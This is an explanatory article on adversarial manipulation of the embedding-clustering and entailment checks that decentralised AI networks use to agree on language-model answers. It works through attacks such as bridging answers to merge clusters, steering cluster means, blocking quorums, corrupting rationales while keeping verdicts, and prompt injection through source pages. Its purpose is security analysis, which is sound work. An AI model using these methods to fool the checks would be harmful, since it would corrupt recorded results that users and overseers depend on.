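# Adversarial manipulation of semantic clustering and entailment checks used to reach agreement on AI-generated text

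## How can a machine decide that two texts say the same thing?

Semantic agreement is the task of settling on one answer when several AI language models have replied to the same question. Models that agree seldom use the same wording, so a system must decide which replies mean the same thing before it can count votes. Most systems use another model to decide this. Some use an encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that software can measure the distance between two texts. Others use a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, or instruct a general language model to compare the two texts. A participant who can manipulate the comparison can change which answer wins, even if no honest participant changes its answer.

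### Agreement on identical messages

The older theory of agreement between computers deals with an easier case, in which honest machines all produce the same output. It centres on the *Byzantine participant*, which may behave arbitrarily, including by lying, staying silent, colluding, or sending different messages to different recipients. Lamport, Shostak and Pease introduced the name in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They imagined generals camped around a city who must agree on one plan by messenger while traitors among them spread confusion, and proved that with oral messages the loyal generals can succeed only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. With three generals and one traitor, a loyal general who hears conflicting reports cannot tell which of the other two is lying. The result predates the name. In a later note on the paper, Lamport credits Shostak with the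 algorithm for four processors and Pease with its generalisation.

The condition is usually written n ≥ 3f+1, where n is the number of participants and f is the maximum number of Byzantine participants the system must tolerate. An honest participant cannot wait for more than n − f messages, because the f Byzantine participants may never send any. Two honest participants may therefore act on different sets of n − f messages, which share at least n − 2f senders. If all the shared senders could be Byzantine, they could tell the first participant that they support one result and tell the second that they support another. To rule this out, n − 2f must be larger than f, which gives n ≥ 3f+1.

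A *quorum* is the number of participants that must back a result before it counts, often 2f+1, where f is the maximum number of Byzantine participants. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) uses a quorum of this size in a protocol where language models sign a joint record of their answer, so at least f+1 of the signers are honest. In the paper's experiments, n is 10 and f is 2, so a quorum is five, and two quorums may have no members in common. To prevent conflicting records, the protocol therefore relies on every honest participant receiving the same set of messages and signing only one result per round.

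This counting depends on honest messages matching. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes that correct machines in the classical protocols carry out the same deterministic step, so their results agree byte for byte. Software can then compare hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if one character of the text changes. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) points out that it is unclear how the classical guarantees apply to language models, whose output is partly random.

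Models from different makers will word an answer differently, and even a single model may give different texts for the same request. This happens even at "temperature 0", where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling at once, which no single user controls. According to a blog post about this work, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different texts, which matched for the first 102 tokens. A system that compared strings or hashes would therefore count honest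 answers from the same model as disagreeing.

### Embeddings and distances

An *embedding* is the list of numbers that an encoder assigns to a text. Training arranges these lists so that texts on similar matters lie close together. For two embeddings u and v, each with d numbers, the standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Angular distance* is the angle between them in radians, θ(u, v) = arccos(cos(u, v)). Some systems use cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v), and others use straight-line distance, which for embeddings of length one satisfies ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v). All of these rank pairs of texts in the same order, so the choice mainly affects how to read a threshold. Xu and Ounis set theirs at 0.65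 radians, about 37 degrees, which is a cosine similarity of 0.80. Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025), in *SINdex*, a method for detecting fabricated answers, use a cosine distance of 0.05, which for a single pair is only 0.32 radians. These thresholds apply to different encoders, and an angle that separates meanings under one may not under another.

"London" alone could answer many questions, so SINdex joins the question to each answer before encoding it.

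Hashing the embedding instead of the text does not guarantee exact agreement. When Xu and Ounis encoded the same texts with the same encoder in a second computing environment, the resulting numbers were within 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ of the originals. That is more than precise enough for measuring angles, but a difference in any digit changes the hash. Rounding the numbers before hashing makes a mismatch less likely but still possible.

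### From distances to groups

A *semantic cluster* is a group of answers that a system treats as having one meaning. The system needs a rule to turn the distances between answers into clusters, and different rules can produce quite different clusters from the same distances.

The most permissive rule links every pair of answers closer than the threshold and treats each connected component, a set of answers joined by chains of links, as one cluster. Two answers in the same cluster can therefore be farther apart than the threshold. Xu and Ounis prove that k answers linked at threshold θ can span an angle of up to (k − 1)θ. With a threshold of 0.65 radians, five answers could span 2.6 radians, or 149 degrees.

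A stricter rule, the ball rule, requires one answer, the centre, to lie within θ of all the others, so no two answers are more than 2θ apart, whatever the group's size. Xu and Ounis found that their specification required a ball, but their software tested only for a connected component. The difference affected 5 of the 73 rounds in which the protocol had certified a shared meaning. The widest group in any round spanned 0.964 radians, within the 1.30 that the ball rule would have allowed.

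SINdex uses hierarchical clustering, which starts with each answer in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the smallest remaining distance exceeds a threshold. The distance between two clusters can be measured between their nearest members, which tends to chain unrelated answers together, or between their farthest members, which lets a single outlier keep two clusters apart. SINdex averages the distances over all pairs of members, one from each cluster. K-medoids fixes the number of clusters, K, in advance and assigns each answer to the nearest of K representatives, which are themselves answers chosen to make these distances as small as possible.

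### Similarity and equivalence

Closeness in embedding space measures similarity, but similar texts can differ in the one detail that matters. In *SECA*, a study of how rewording a question can lead a model into error, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) compare a question that asks for p when 24 = 2p with an identically worded one that asks for p when 24 = 3p. The two differ by one character and would pass as semantically similar, but their answers are 12 and 8. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" looks much less like the first question but is equivalent to it. Liang and colleagues define equivalence in natural language as mutual entailment, meaning that each text follows logically from the other.

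*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes using either a specialised classifier or a general language model for this task. *Two-way entailment* counts two texts as equivalent only if each entails the other. A one-way test would wrongly treat "the bridge opened on 19 March 1932" and "the bridge opened in 1932" as equivalent, because the first entails the second even though the second doesn't give the day.

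### Grouping by entailment

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned two-way entailment into a procedure for grouping answers. They sampled several answers to one question from one language model and processed them in order:

1. The first answer opens the first cluster.
2. For the next answer, the algorithm takes the first member of an existing cluster as its representative, and puts the question in front of both texts.
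3. An NLI model tests whether the representative entails the new answer, and then whether the new answer entails the representative.
4. If both tests return "entailment", the new answer joins that cluster. Otherwise the algorithm goes on to the next cluster.
5. An answer that matches no representative opens a cluster of its own.

The procedure is greedy in that it never revisits an assignment. Comparing each answer with only one representative per cluster means that ten answers require at most 45 pairwise comparisons, and fewer when many of them agree. This shortcut relies on sameness of meaning being transitive, so an answer that matches one member of a cluster should match them all. NLI model outputs are not strictly transitive, however, and Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters might depend on the order of the comparisons, though they saw no noticeable problem in practice.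 Their classifier agreed with human labels on 92.7% of samples from one set of trivia questions and about 95% from a set of reading questions. Its accuracy fell to 61% when they made the language model's sampling so random that many answers were nonsense.

The purpose of the grouping was to measure how unsure a model is. If p(s | x) is the probability that the model gives answer s to question x, then the probability of a meaning c is the sum over all the answers that express it, p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x) for s in c. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of these sums:

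SE(x) = − Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over all meanings c

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, the first two merge into one meaning with probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy drops to 0.33, while the entropy over wordings stays at 0.94. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) later added a discrete version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It doesn't need the model's probabilities because it uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster as the probability of that meaning. They also settled on GPT-3.5, a general language model, to judge entailment. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 at predicting wrong answers, against 0.691 for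 entropy over wordings. AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

These experiments had no adversary. Farquhar and colleagues drew all the answers to a question from one model and varied only the random seed, so nobody chose words to influence the clustering. Kuhn and colleagues state that their method does not protect against a model capable of deception, and Farquhar and colleagues likewise exclude from their scope models that systematically mislead the user. A committee of separate participants differs because each one chooses its own text.

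### The return to embeddings

Some later methods drop the NLI model and cluster embeddings directly. Abdaljalil and colleagues do this in *SINdex* because they consider NLI models slow and too dependent on word choice. With 200 answers per question, their method ran 60 times faster than existing ones. To illustrate the problem with word choice, they use six answers to a question about the third planet from the sun. Their method forms three clusters, for Earth, Saturn and Mars. Two-way entailment forms five, in part because "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn" but not the reverse. The NLI model is right to separate these two answers under the definition of equivalence, but they belong together if only the planet matters. SINdex also reports AUROC gains of up to 9.3% over earlier methods, but it counted an answer as correct when its embedding was close enough to that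 of the reference answer. This test may favour a method that itself relies on embeddings.

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, use K-medoids to make the grouping easier to inspect. An NLI verdict gives little insight into why two answers were grouped together, whereas a medoid is an actual answer that a person can read, and the tightness of its cluster is a number they can check. The method tries several values of K, rejects any result with a loose cluster, and weighs the spread within clusters against the distance between them. The researchers report competitive results with limited loss of accuracy. However, they tuned the thresholds separately for each pairing of model and question set, based on how well the resulting scores predicted known errors. A committee facing new questions would have no known errors to tune on.

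### Five answers under five rules

A small example brings out how much depends on the rule. Five participants say when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened:

- A: "It opened in 1932."
- B: "It opened on 19 March 1932."
- C: "19 March 1932."
- D: "It opened in March 1932."
- E: "It opened in 1923."

Only E is wrong. Suppose the embeddings lie along a single arc, with E at 0 radians, A at 0.15, D at 0.60, B at 1.10 and C at 1.30, so that the distance between two answers is the difference between their positions. This illustration uses invented positions and assumes that the NLI model makes no mistakes.

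| Rule | Resulting groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Connected components, 0.65 rad | A, B, C, D, E together | 5 |
| Largest ball, 0.65 rad | A, B, D, E around D; C left out | 4 |
| Hierarchical, average cosine distance 0.05 | A, E / B, C / D | 2 |
| K-medoids with K = 2 | A, D, E / B, C | 3 |
| Greedy two-way entailment | A / B, C / D / E | 2 |

With five participants and at most one of them Byzantine, a quorum is three. Connected components, the ball and K-medoids each produce a quorum that includes E, the answer with the wrong year, which sits close to A because the two sentences differ only in the order of two digits. The ball also leaves out C, a correct and complete date. Two-way entailment correctly isolates E but produces no quorum, although four of the five answers are true and compatible with one another. The discrete semantic entropy of the five answers is 0 under connected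 components and 1.33 under two-way entailment.

If a more lenient NLI model classified A and D as equivalent, and D and B, but not A and B, the clusters would depend on the order in which the texts were processed. Processing A first, followed by D and B, would put A and D together and leave B in its own cluster. Starting with D would put all three in one cluster and produce a quorum.

Farquhar and colleagues found in real data that clustering can separate a year from a full date. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The clustering therefore marked the model as uncertain, though the researchers thought the difference probably did not matter for that question.

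## Where are such checks used to reach agreement, and what can a dishonest participant do?

Checks on meaning matter most where strangers run the models and money is at stake. In a decentralised AI network, anyone with a suitable computer can join, answer questions and earn fees, and a user cannot see which model produced an answer. Cryptography can prove that a computer ran a particular model, but the proof is very slow to produce. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that needs 13 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times as long as the run itself.

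Network designers have therefore looked in the answers for evidence that takes less work to obtain. The Gaia network compares each participant's answers with those of its peers. GenLayer has a group of validators accept or reject one proposed answer. A family of designs called Proof of Quality pays evaluators to score answers.

### Gaia and the search for outliers

Gaia consists of computers, called nodes, that each serve a language model with a knowledge base, a collection of documents the model consults. Nodes are grouped into domains, and the operators in a domain all promise to run the same model and knowledge base. A popular domain can have more than 1,000 nodes, and some operators may save money by running a smaller model than they promised. Yuan and colleagues propose to catch them by asking every node in a domain the same questions and looking for answers far from the rest in embedding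 space.

Their method asks node m the same question q a total of n times and turns each answer into an embedding of z = 1,536 numbers. The average of the n embeddings is the node's mean point, X̄(q, m). The difference between two nodes is the straight-line distance between their mean points:

D = ‖X̄(q, m) − X̄(q, m′)‖

To measure how much a node's own answers vary, the method takes the standard deviation σⱼ of each of the 1,536 numbers across the n answers, and combines them into a single figure, the scatter:

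σ̄(q, m) = √((σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_z²) / z)

Two nodes count as running different software if the distance exceeds three times their combined scatter:

D > 3 × (σ̄(q, m) + σ̄(q, m′))

To test this rule, Yuan and colleagues ran three nodes, one each on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. They asked each node 20 factual questions, such as the capital of Japan, 25 times each, which produced 1,500 answers. They report that the average distances between models were 32 to 65 times the largest scatter within any model, and conclude that the models are reliably distinguishable.

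This ratio has two problems. The smaller one is an arithmetic mismatch. The text gives the largest scatter as 0.0062, for Llama, but the published ratios are correct only if it was about 0.0048. With 0.0062, they fall to between 25 and 51.

The larger problem is that the distance and the scatter are on different scales. The distance adds up squared differences over all 1,536 numbers, while the scatter averages over them. If two embeddings differ by 0.01 in every number, the distance between them is 0.39, but the average difference per number is 0.01. Multiplying the scatter by √1536, or about 39, puts it on the same scale as the distance. Llama's scatter of 0.0062 then becomes 0.24, which is the typical distance between one of Llama's answers and the mean of its answers.

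| Pair of models | Average distance | Published ratio | Ratio using 0.0062 | Ratio on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B and Gemma 27B | 0.156 | 32.5 | 25.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 8B and Gemma 9B | 0.313 | 65.2 | 50.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama 8B and Gemma 27B | 0.314 | 65.4 | 50.7 | 1.3 |

On a common scale, none of the pairs would pass the three-times-scatter rule. Llama and Gemma 27B, for example, would need to be more than 1.2 apart.

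The experiment still supports a weaker claim about means. Averaging 25 independent answers cuts the scatter by a factor of five, so even with Llama's scatter, two means from the same model would differ by about 0.07 by chance. The measured gaps of 0.16 to 0.31 are two to nearly five times as large. A validator that repeats a question 25 times can therefore expect to tell these models apart on average, but perhaps not on every question. For example, the two Gemma models were only 0.067 apart when asked for the atomic number of oxygen.

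The evidence is much weaker for single answers. With a scatter of 0.24 for every model, an honest answer typically lies 0.24 from the honest mean and an answer from one of the other models lies 0.29 to 0.40 from it, which is close enough for many answers to overlap. A validator that knew the mean points of both models could separate their answers better by measuring only along the line between those points. Yuan and colleagues did not measure the scatter along that line. It would be just 0.0062, and the published ratio would be a fair guide, if answers varied equally in all 1,536 directions, but answers to a question are unlikely to vary so evenly.

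They also tested whether answers reveal a node's knowledge base. Two nodes ran the same Gemma model, one with the Wikipedia page on Paris and the other with the page on London. The average distance between their means was 0.086, and the scatter was 0.0072. On the common scale that scatter is 0.28, so chance alone would separate two sets of 25 answers from a single node by about 0.08. The average distance between the two nodes was barely larger. Some questions separated them better, and the largest gap, 0.188, came from a question about how many bridges Philip Augustus built in Paris.

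The largest gap between models was 0.53, on the question of who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The models are unlikely to have disagreed about the author, so the embeddings probably reflected differences in length and style. These differences help identify a model, but they would mislead a system checking whether two answers mean the same thing.

In the proposed network, approved validators would poll nodes throughout each 12-hour period with random questions from a set that the domain's owner supplies. At the end of the period, one randomly chosen validator would combine the results. A node flagged as an outlier could lose its reward, be suspended or forfeit part of its deposit. The experiment did not test this scheme against an adversary. Each node answered with its own model, and none tried to imitate another model's style or to recognise test questions and pass them to the model it had promised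 to run.

### GenLayer and the equivalence principle

GenLayer is a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly without a central operator. Its contracts are programs that can read web pages and consult language models, so a contract could settle a bet by looking up who won a football match. GenLayer gives each such task to a group of validators, which run various models. One validator, the leader, carries out the task and proposes a result. The others carry it out independently and submit encrypted votes, which they reveal only later, so they cannot copy one another.

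If a majority accepts the leader's result, the contract receives it, subject to appeal. If a majority rejects it, another leader takes over. If the validators still cannot agree, the task ends as "undetermined" and the contract stays unchanged.

The developer of each contract decides what counts as agreement. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle*, a guide for developers, describes three ready-made checks:

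- *Strict equality.* Every validator performs the same task, and its result must match the leader's exactly. This suits stable data, once software has put the results into a standard format.
- *Comparative.* Each validator produces its own answer, and a language model decides whether it is equivalent to the leader's under a principle that the developer has written. The principle might require the outcome to match exactly and everything else to be similar.
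- *Non-comparative.* Validators do not produce an answer of their own. They read the same source as the leader and use a language model to judge whether the leader's answer meets stated criteria, for example that a summary contains nothing missing from the article.

The comparative and non-comparative checks both place the leader's text in the prompt of the model that judges it. A dishonest leader can therefore write text meant to influence that model as well as the reader. Validators can adapt the wording of these prompts to suit their own models, so two honest validators may apply the same principle with different strictness.

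GenLayer expects most developers to write their own checks, which typically compare a few fields or allow a small numerical difference. In one example, validators accept the leader's price if it is within 2% of their own, measured against the leader's figure. If they all find a price of 100, a dishonest leader can report anything from about 98.04 to 102.04, and will presumably choose whichever end pays best. Another example allows quality scores to differ by one point out of ten, but if either score is zero, both must be, because zero means rejection.

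The guide warns developers never to trust the leader. It notes that a check that only confirms the answer's format leaves the leader to decide the content alone. Yet its main example leaves part of the answer unchecked. The leader reads a web page about a match and returns the winner, the score and an "analysis" that explains the result. Validators compare the winner and the score but ignore the analysis, because two models will always word it differently. The contract then stores all three, so a leader that reports the correct score can attach a false account of the match to a result that the network has accepted. Developers can avoid this by storing only the fields that validators compare, an option the guide mentions for contracts that do not need the analysis.

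A loosely worded principle can cause problems even when everyone is honest. In a blog post, GenLayer describes an insurance contract that treats "yes, there is a hurricane" and "yes, a hurricane is making landfall" as equivalent because both confirm a hurricane, but acknowledges that landfall could be a very important detail. If the policy pays only on landfall, a leader could report landfall while the hurricane was still at sea, and validators following that principle would accept the answer.

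### Proof of Quality

*Proof of Quality* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which participants agree on a score without needing to compare two answers. A single node answers the user's query. Several assessors then pass the query and the answer to a cross-encoder, a small model that reads two texts together and returns one number. The network averages their scores, and the node's pay rises with the average.

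The assessors divide a separate reward among themselves. Assessor i, with score sᵢ, receives a share proportional to exp(−β(sᵢ − s̄)²), where s̄ is the average score and β controls how sharply the share falls as a score moves away from the average. Each assessor publishes its score encrypted and releases the key only after enough scores have been submitted, which prevents lazy assessors from copying others' scores.

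Lazy assessors can still guess, and the results suggest that guessing would be easy. Zhang and colleagues scored five models' answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' average scores all lay between 7.59 and 7.89, and the spread within each model was only about half a point. An assessor who always submitted 7.8 would usually come close to the average without reading anything.

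The scores also tracked accuracy poorly. Their correlation with GPT-4's grades for the same answers ranged from −0.06 for Llama 3 70B to 0.35 for Mixtral, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cross-encoder can detect missing information but not subtle differences in accuracy. A fluent answer with one false detail might therefore earn as much as a correct one.

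Their security argument assumes that every attacker wants to maximise profit from taking part, and it excludes anyone who would misbehave at a loss. An attacker with an outside interest in the answer, such as an insurance policyholder, may be willing to give up a small fee to change it.

Later versions still separate the nodes that answer from the nodes that evaluate. *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) factors the cost of running each model into rewards. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) test scoring rules meant to withstand dishonest evaluators. These evaluators add random noise to their scores, inflate them, lower them, or lie only occasionally. They do not alter the answers, so the experiments do not test answers written to fool an honest evaluator.

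An honest evaluator can also do damage if its model measures the wrong thing. In *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared several automatic scores with a reference measure of quality on 2,000 outputs. Embedding similarity to a reference answer correlated with that measure at 0.733. A score from NLI-style models, which judged whether the output fitted the query, correlated at −0.437, so worse answers tended to receive higher scores. The correlation was negative only for question answering and was weakly positive for summaries.

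A working network has no reference answer, so it cannot score a node's answer by its embedding similarity to one. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PoQ-Judge*, therefore trained small models to score an answer given only the query. On 300 held-out outputs, the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.747 with a quality measure based on word overlap with a reference answer. The correlation was 0.830 for question answering but only 0.199 for summaries. Tian and colleagues attribute the low correlation mainly to the measure, since a good summary can share few words with the reference. The result therefore doesn't show how well the judge would score summaries in practice.

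### Attackers and what they can see

In these designs, a dishonest participant's powers depend on its role. The author of a web page can also influence the result without joining the network.

| Attacker | What it controls | What it can see before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | The proposed answer, including any text that validators do not compare | The question and the sources |
| Voter | Its vote or, where the system clusters answers, an answer of its own | Nothing from other voters, or all their answers, depending on the protocol |
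| Evaluator | A score | The answer, but not the other scores while they are encrypted |
| Author of a source page | Evidence that honest participants read | Possibly the question, if it is public or predictable |

Xu, Ounis and colleagues distinguish *static* attackers, which prepare their answers without seeing the honest answers from the same round, from *rushing* attackers, which read them first. A rushing attacker can copy the vocabulary of the honest answers, find out which verdict is ahead, and place its text where it will have the most effect. The protocol that Xu and colleagues tested certified a result on 72% of tasks with static attackers and 64% with rushing ones.

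Encrypting submissions can stop voters from seeing each other's answers before they submit their own, but an attacker can still try to predict honest answers by asking the same public models that honest participants are likely to use. The attacker may also know the encoder, the threshold and the voting rule, since participants need these to follow the protocol. Tian and colleagues assume that their dishonest evaluators know all the protocol's settings.

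Whoever writes a source page poses a different problem, because every honest participant may read the same false information. OpenAI describes how a web page can steer a model with misleading content or hidden instructions, known as prompt injection. GenLayer's *Prompt Injection* lists it as a risk for contracts too. Independent checking gives little protection if all the validators fetch the same page. The usual limit of f Byzantine participants does not cover this attack, since every participant may be following the protocol.

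### Four goals

An attacker may want to control the verdict, the short decision in an answer, such as "supported" or "insufficient evidence". Xu and colleagues found, while auditing their own protocol, that two attackers among ten participants could do this. Suppose the eight honest participants split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence". If both attackers choose "supported", the vote is tied at five each. The protocol's published tie-break rule favoured "supported", and the five answers on that side were enough for a quorum if they lay close enough together in embedding space. The protocol would then certify the verdict that most honest participants had rejected. Xu and colleagues fixed the flaw by requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote. This reduced the share of tasks with a certified result by two percentage points under static attack and did not change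 it under rushing attack.

Other attackers leave the verdict unchanged but corrupt the rationale, the free text that justifies it, in what Xu and colleagues call a verdict-preserving attack. Counting votes cannot detect this, because the attacker votes with the honest majority. A dishonest leader could do the same with the unchecked analysis in GenLayer's example, without having to deceive a comparison model. The harm comes later, when someone relies on the recorded reasons to review the decision or settle a similar case.

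A third goal is to merge distinct answers, so that support for one claim counts towards another. In the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, three of the five rules placed the wrong year in the largest cluster. An attacker would try to cause such a merger deliberately, by submitting an answer that gets the important detail wrong but that the system still groups with the honest ones. A leader has an even stronger incentive to do this, because the contract stores the leader's wording, not the wording of the validators who accepted it.

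Finally, an attacker may try to prevent agreement, either by splitting honest answers into clusters too small for a quorum or by voting against everything. In a GenLayer group of five, two dishonest validators can form a majority against an honest leader's result if one honest validator also disagrees with it. Even a delay can profit someone who would have to pay out once the network agreed. Stricter checks make agreement easier to block, because honest answers that differ only in wording are more likely to fail the comparison.

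## Can an adversary steer or split clusters of answers?

An attacker who controls a few answers can pull a group's average towards those answers, merge groups that should stay separate, or keep honest answers from forming a group large enough for a quorum. The damage depends on the clustering rule. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below have ten participants, two of them hostile, a quorum of five, and the threshold of 0.65 radians that Xu and Ounis use. The answers sit at invented positions along a single arc, as in the Sydney Harbour Bridge example.

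### Steering the average

Some systems represent a cluster by its mean direction, which they find by adding up the embeddings and scaling the sum to length one. If h honest answers lie at angle 0 and b hostile answers lie at angle φ, the mean direction moves by an angle δ, where

tan δ = b sin φ / (h + b cos φ)

With eight honest answers and two hostile ones at 0.6 radians, the right-hand side is 1.129/9.651, so the mean moves by about 0.12 radians, or 7 degrees. More extreme answers help the attacker little. The largest shift satisfies sin δ = b/h, which gives 0.25 radians here. It requires hostile answers at 1.82 radians, where any threshold would expose them. An attacker who stays within 0.65 radians of the honest answers can move the mean by at most 0.13 radians.

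Even a shift this small can matter if the software uses the mean to decide which answers belong to the group. Suppose seven honest answers lie at 0 and an eighth, worded differently, lies at −0.6. The honest mean is then −0.07, and the eighth answer is 0.53 away, inside the threshold. Adding two hostile answers at 0.6 moves the mean to 0.06. The eighth answer is now 0.66 away and falls outside the threshold, while the hostile answers, 0.54 away, are inside it.

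Xu and Ounis use a geometric median instead of a mean. In the example with eight identical honest answers, the geometric median would not move.

### Joining separate groups

A hostile answer can also join two groups that disagree. Suppose four honest answers lie at 0 radians and four at 1.2. The groups are too far apart to link, and neither has a quorum. One hostile answer at 0.6 is within the threshold of both, so the connected-component rule puts all nine answers in a single cluster. The system would record nearly unanimous agreement among participants who were evenly divided.

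The stricter ball rule does not prevent this, because the bridge can serve as the centre. Under either rule, a single bridge can join groups up to 2θ (1.3 radians) apart.

The two rules differ on longer chains, since a connected component of k answers can span up to (k − 1)θ. For example, four answers at 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 radians form one component because each is within 0.65 of its neighbour, although the ends are 103 degrees apart. No answer can be the centre of a ball containing all four, since even the middle two are each 1.2 radians from the farther end.

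A chain needs at least four answers to fail the ball test, because any three connected answers include one that links directly to the other two. Xu and Ounis state that three are enough. Their proof uses three evenly spaced points and says that each lies 2θ from one of the others, but this is true only of the two ends, since the middle point is θ from both.

This correction affects how much protection the ball rule offers. Under the connected-component rule, two hostile answers at 0.6 and 1.2 can link honest groups at 0 and 1.8, and the ball rule stops that merger. But if each honest group has four members, a ball around 0.6 contains the group at 0 and both hostile answers, while a ball around 1.2 contains the group at 1.8 and both hostile answers. Each ball has six members, enough for a quorum, so a tie-break must choose between them.

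Honest answers can also link hostile answers to a cluster. Xu and Ounis tested hostile answers that gave the majority's verdict but replaced its reasoning, with ten attacks in each of two settings. Only 30% and 40% of these answers lay within 0.65 radians of the honest centre, but 70% and 80% entered the certified cluster. They attribute the difference to chaining through honest answers. A ball test might not remove all of this chaining, because the ball can be centred on any member, and most of the certified clusters in their main experiment would have passed such a test.

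### Keeping a group below the quorum

Under the connected-component rule with a fixed threshold, an extra answer can add links but never break one, so an attacker cannot split an existing group and can only withhold support. For example, if eight honest participants divide four to four, two hostile participants can leave both groups one short of a quorum by submitting unrelated answers.

Rules that average over members give the attacker more power. Suppose the network tolerates three Byzantine participants, so that the quorum is seven. Four honest answers lie at 0 and four at 0.6, and the system merges clusters whose average angular distance is at most 0.65. Without interference, it puts all eight together. Two hostile answers at −0.4 change the outcome, because hierarchical clustering merges the nearest clusters first and so joins them to the answers at 0. The average distance from this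 cluster of six to the remaining four is

(4 × 0.6 + 2 × 1.0) / 6 = 0.73

This exceeds the threshold, so the system stops with groups of six and four and reaches no agreement.

K-medoids has a different weakness, because it fixes the number of clusters in advance. With K = 2, it correctly separates five honest answers at 0 from three at 0.5. If an attacker adds two answers at 1.5, there are three groups but still only two clusters. Merging the honest groups gives a total distance to the medoids of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, while keeping them apart and putting the hostile answers with the group at 0.5 gives 2 × 1.0 = 2.0. The algorithm minimizes this total, so it merges the honest groups. An attacker can therefore cause a merger using answers that are far from both groups.

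### Earlier attacks on clustering

Security researchers studied such attacks long before anyone clustered language models' answers. Antivirus companies, for example, cluster malicious programs they collect from the internet, and the people who write those programs can submit samples of their own. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) credits Dutrisac and Skillicorn with the idea of bridging in 2008. Dutrisac and Skillicorn also showed that an attacker can hide points by placing them just outside the border of an existing cluster.

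Biggio and colleagues attacked single-linkage clustering, a hierarchical method that repeatedly merges the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. Stopping it at a fixed distance gives the same groups as connected components. With k clusters, k − 1 shortest connections join them in the hierarchy, and the attack considers only points along those connections. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2018) describes a version that tries each of these points and keeps the most damaging one.

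In an experiment on 475 malware samples, adding bridging points equal to 5% of the data raised the number of clusters from about nine to between 20 and 25. A second experiment used 990 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6. When the attacker controlled 0.2% of the data, about two images, the number of clusters rose from three to 100, the maximum allowed. At 1%, images of a single digit were spread over about 34 clusters. Randomly placed points had no effect on the existing clusters in either experiment, because each point formed its own cluster.

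Bridges split clusters here instead of merging them because the software could choose a new cut-off after each addition, and the researchers had it pick the one that best preserved the original groups. To keep two bridged digits apart, it had to cut at a shorter distance, which also broke up the looser groups. A protocol with a fixed threshold cannot adjust its cut-off, so the bridged clusters would merge.

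These attackers had full knowledge of the data and the algorithm, an assumption that later work relaxed. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) presents an attack that doesn't require knowledge of the algorithm. It alters one sample without making it look like an outlier, and this causes other, unaltered samples to change cluster, as happens to the honest answers in the hierarchical example above. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (2019) also examines whether an attack on one clustering method works on others. Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, assume only that the attacker can submit data and see the result. They found that ensembles, which combine several clusterings, were also sensitive to the attack.

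Biggio and colleagues expected methods based on averages to resist poisoning better than single linkage, but did not test this. They also noted that an attacker who knows where a bridge should go must still produce a real object that lands there. This was easy with images, where each pixel is one coordinate, but with text the attacker has to find words whose embedding falls at the chosen point.

### Writing text for a chosen position

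Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) showed in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* that attackers can find such words. A *semantic collision* is a text that a model judges equivalent to an unrelated text. It is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a tiny change to the input produces a very different output. Song and colleagues assumed full access to the model, so they could calculate which wording changes would raise the similarity score.

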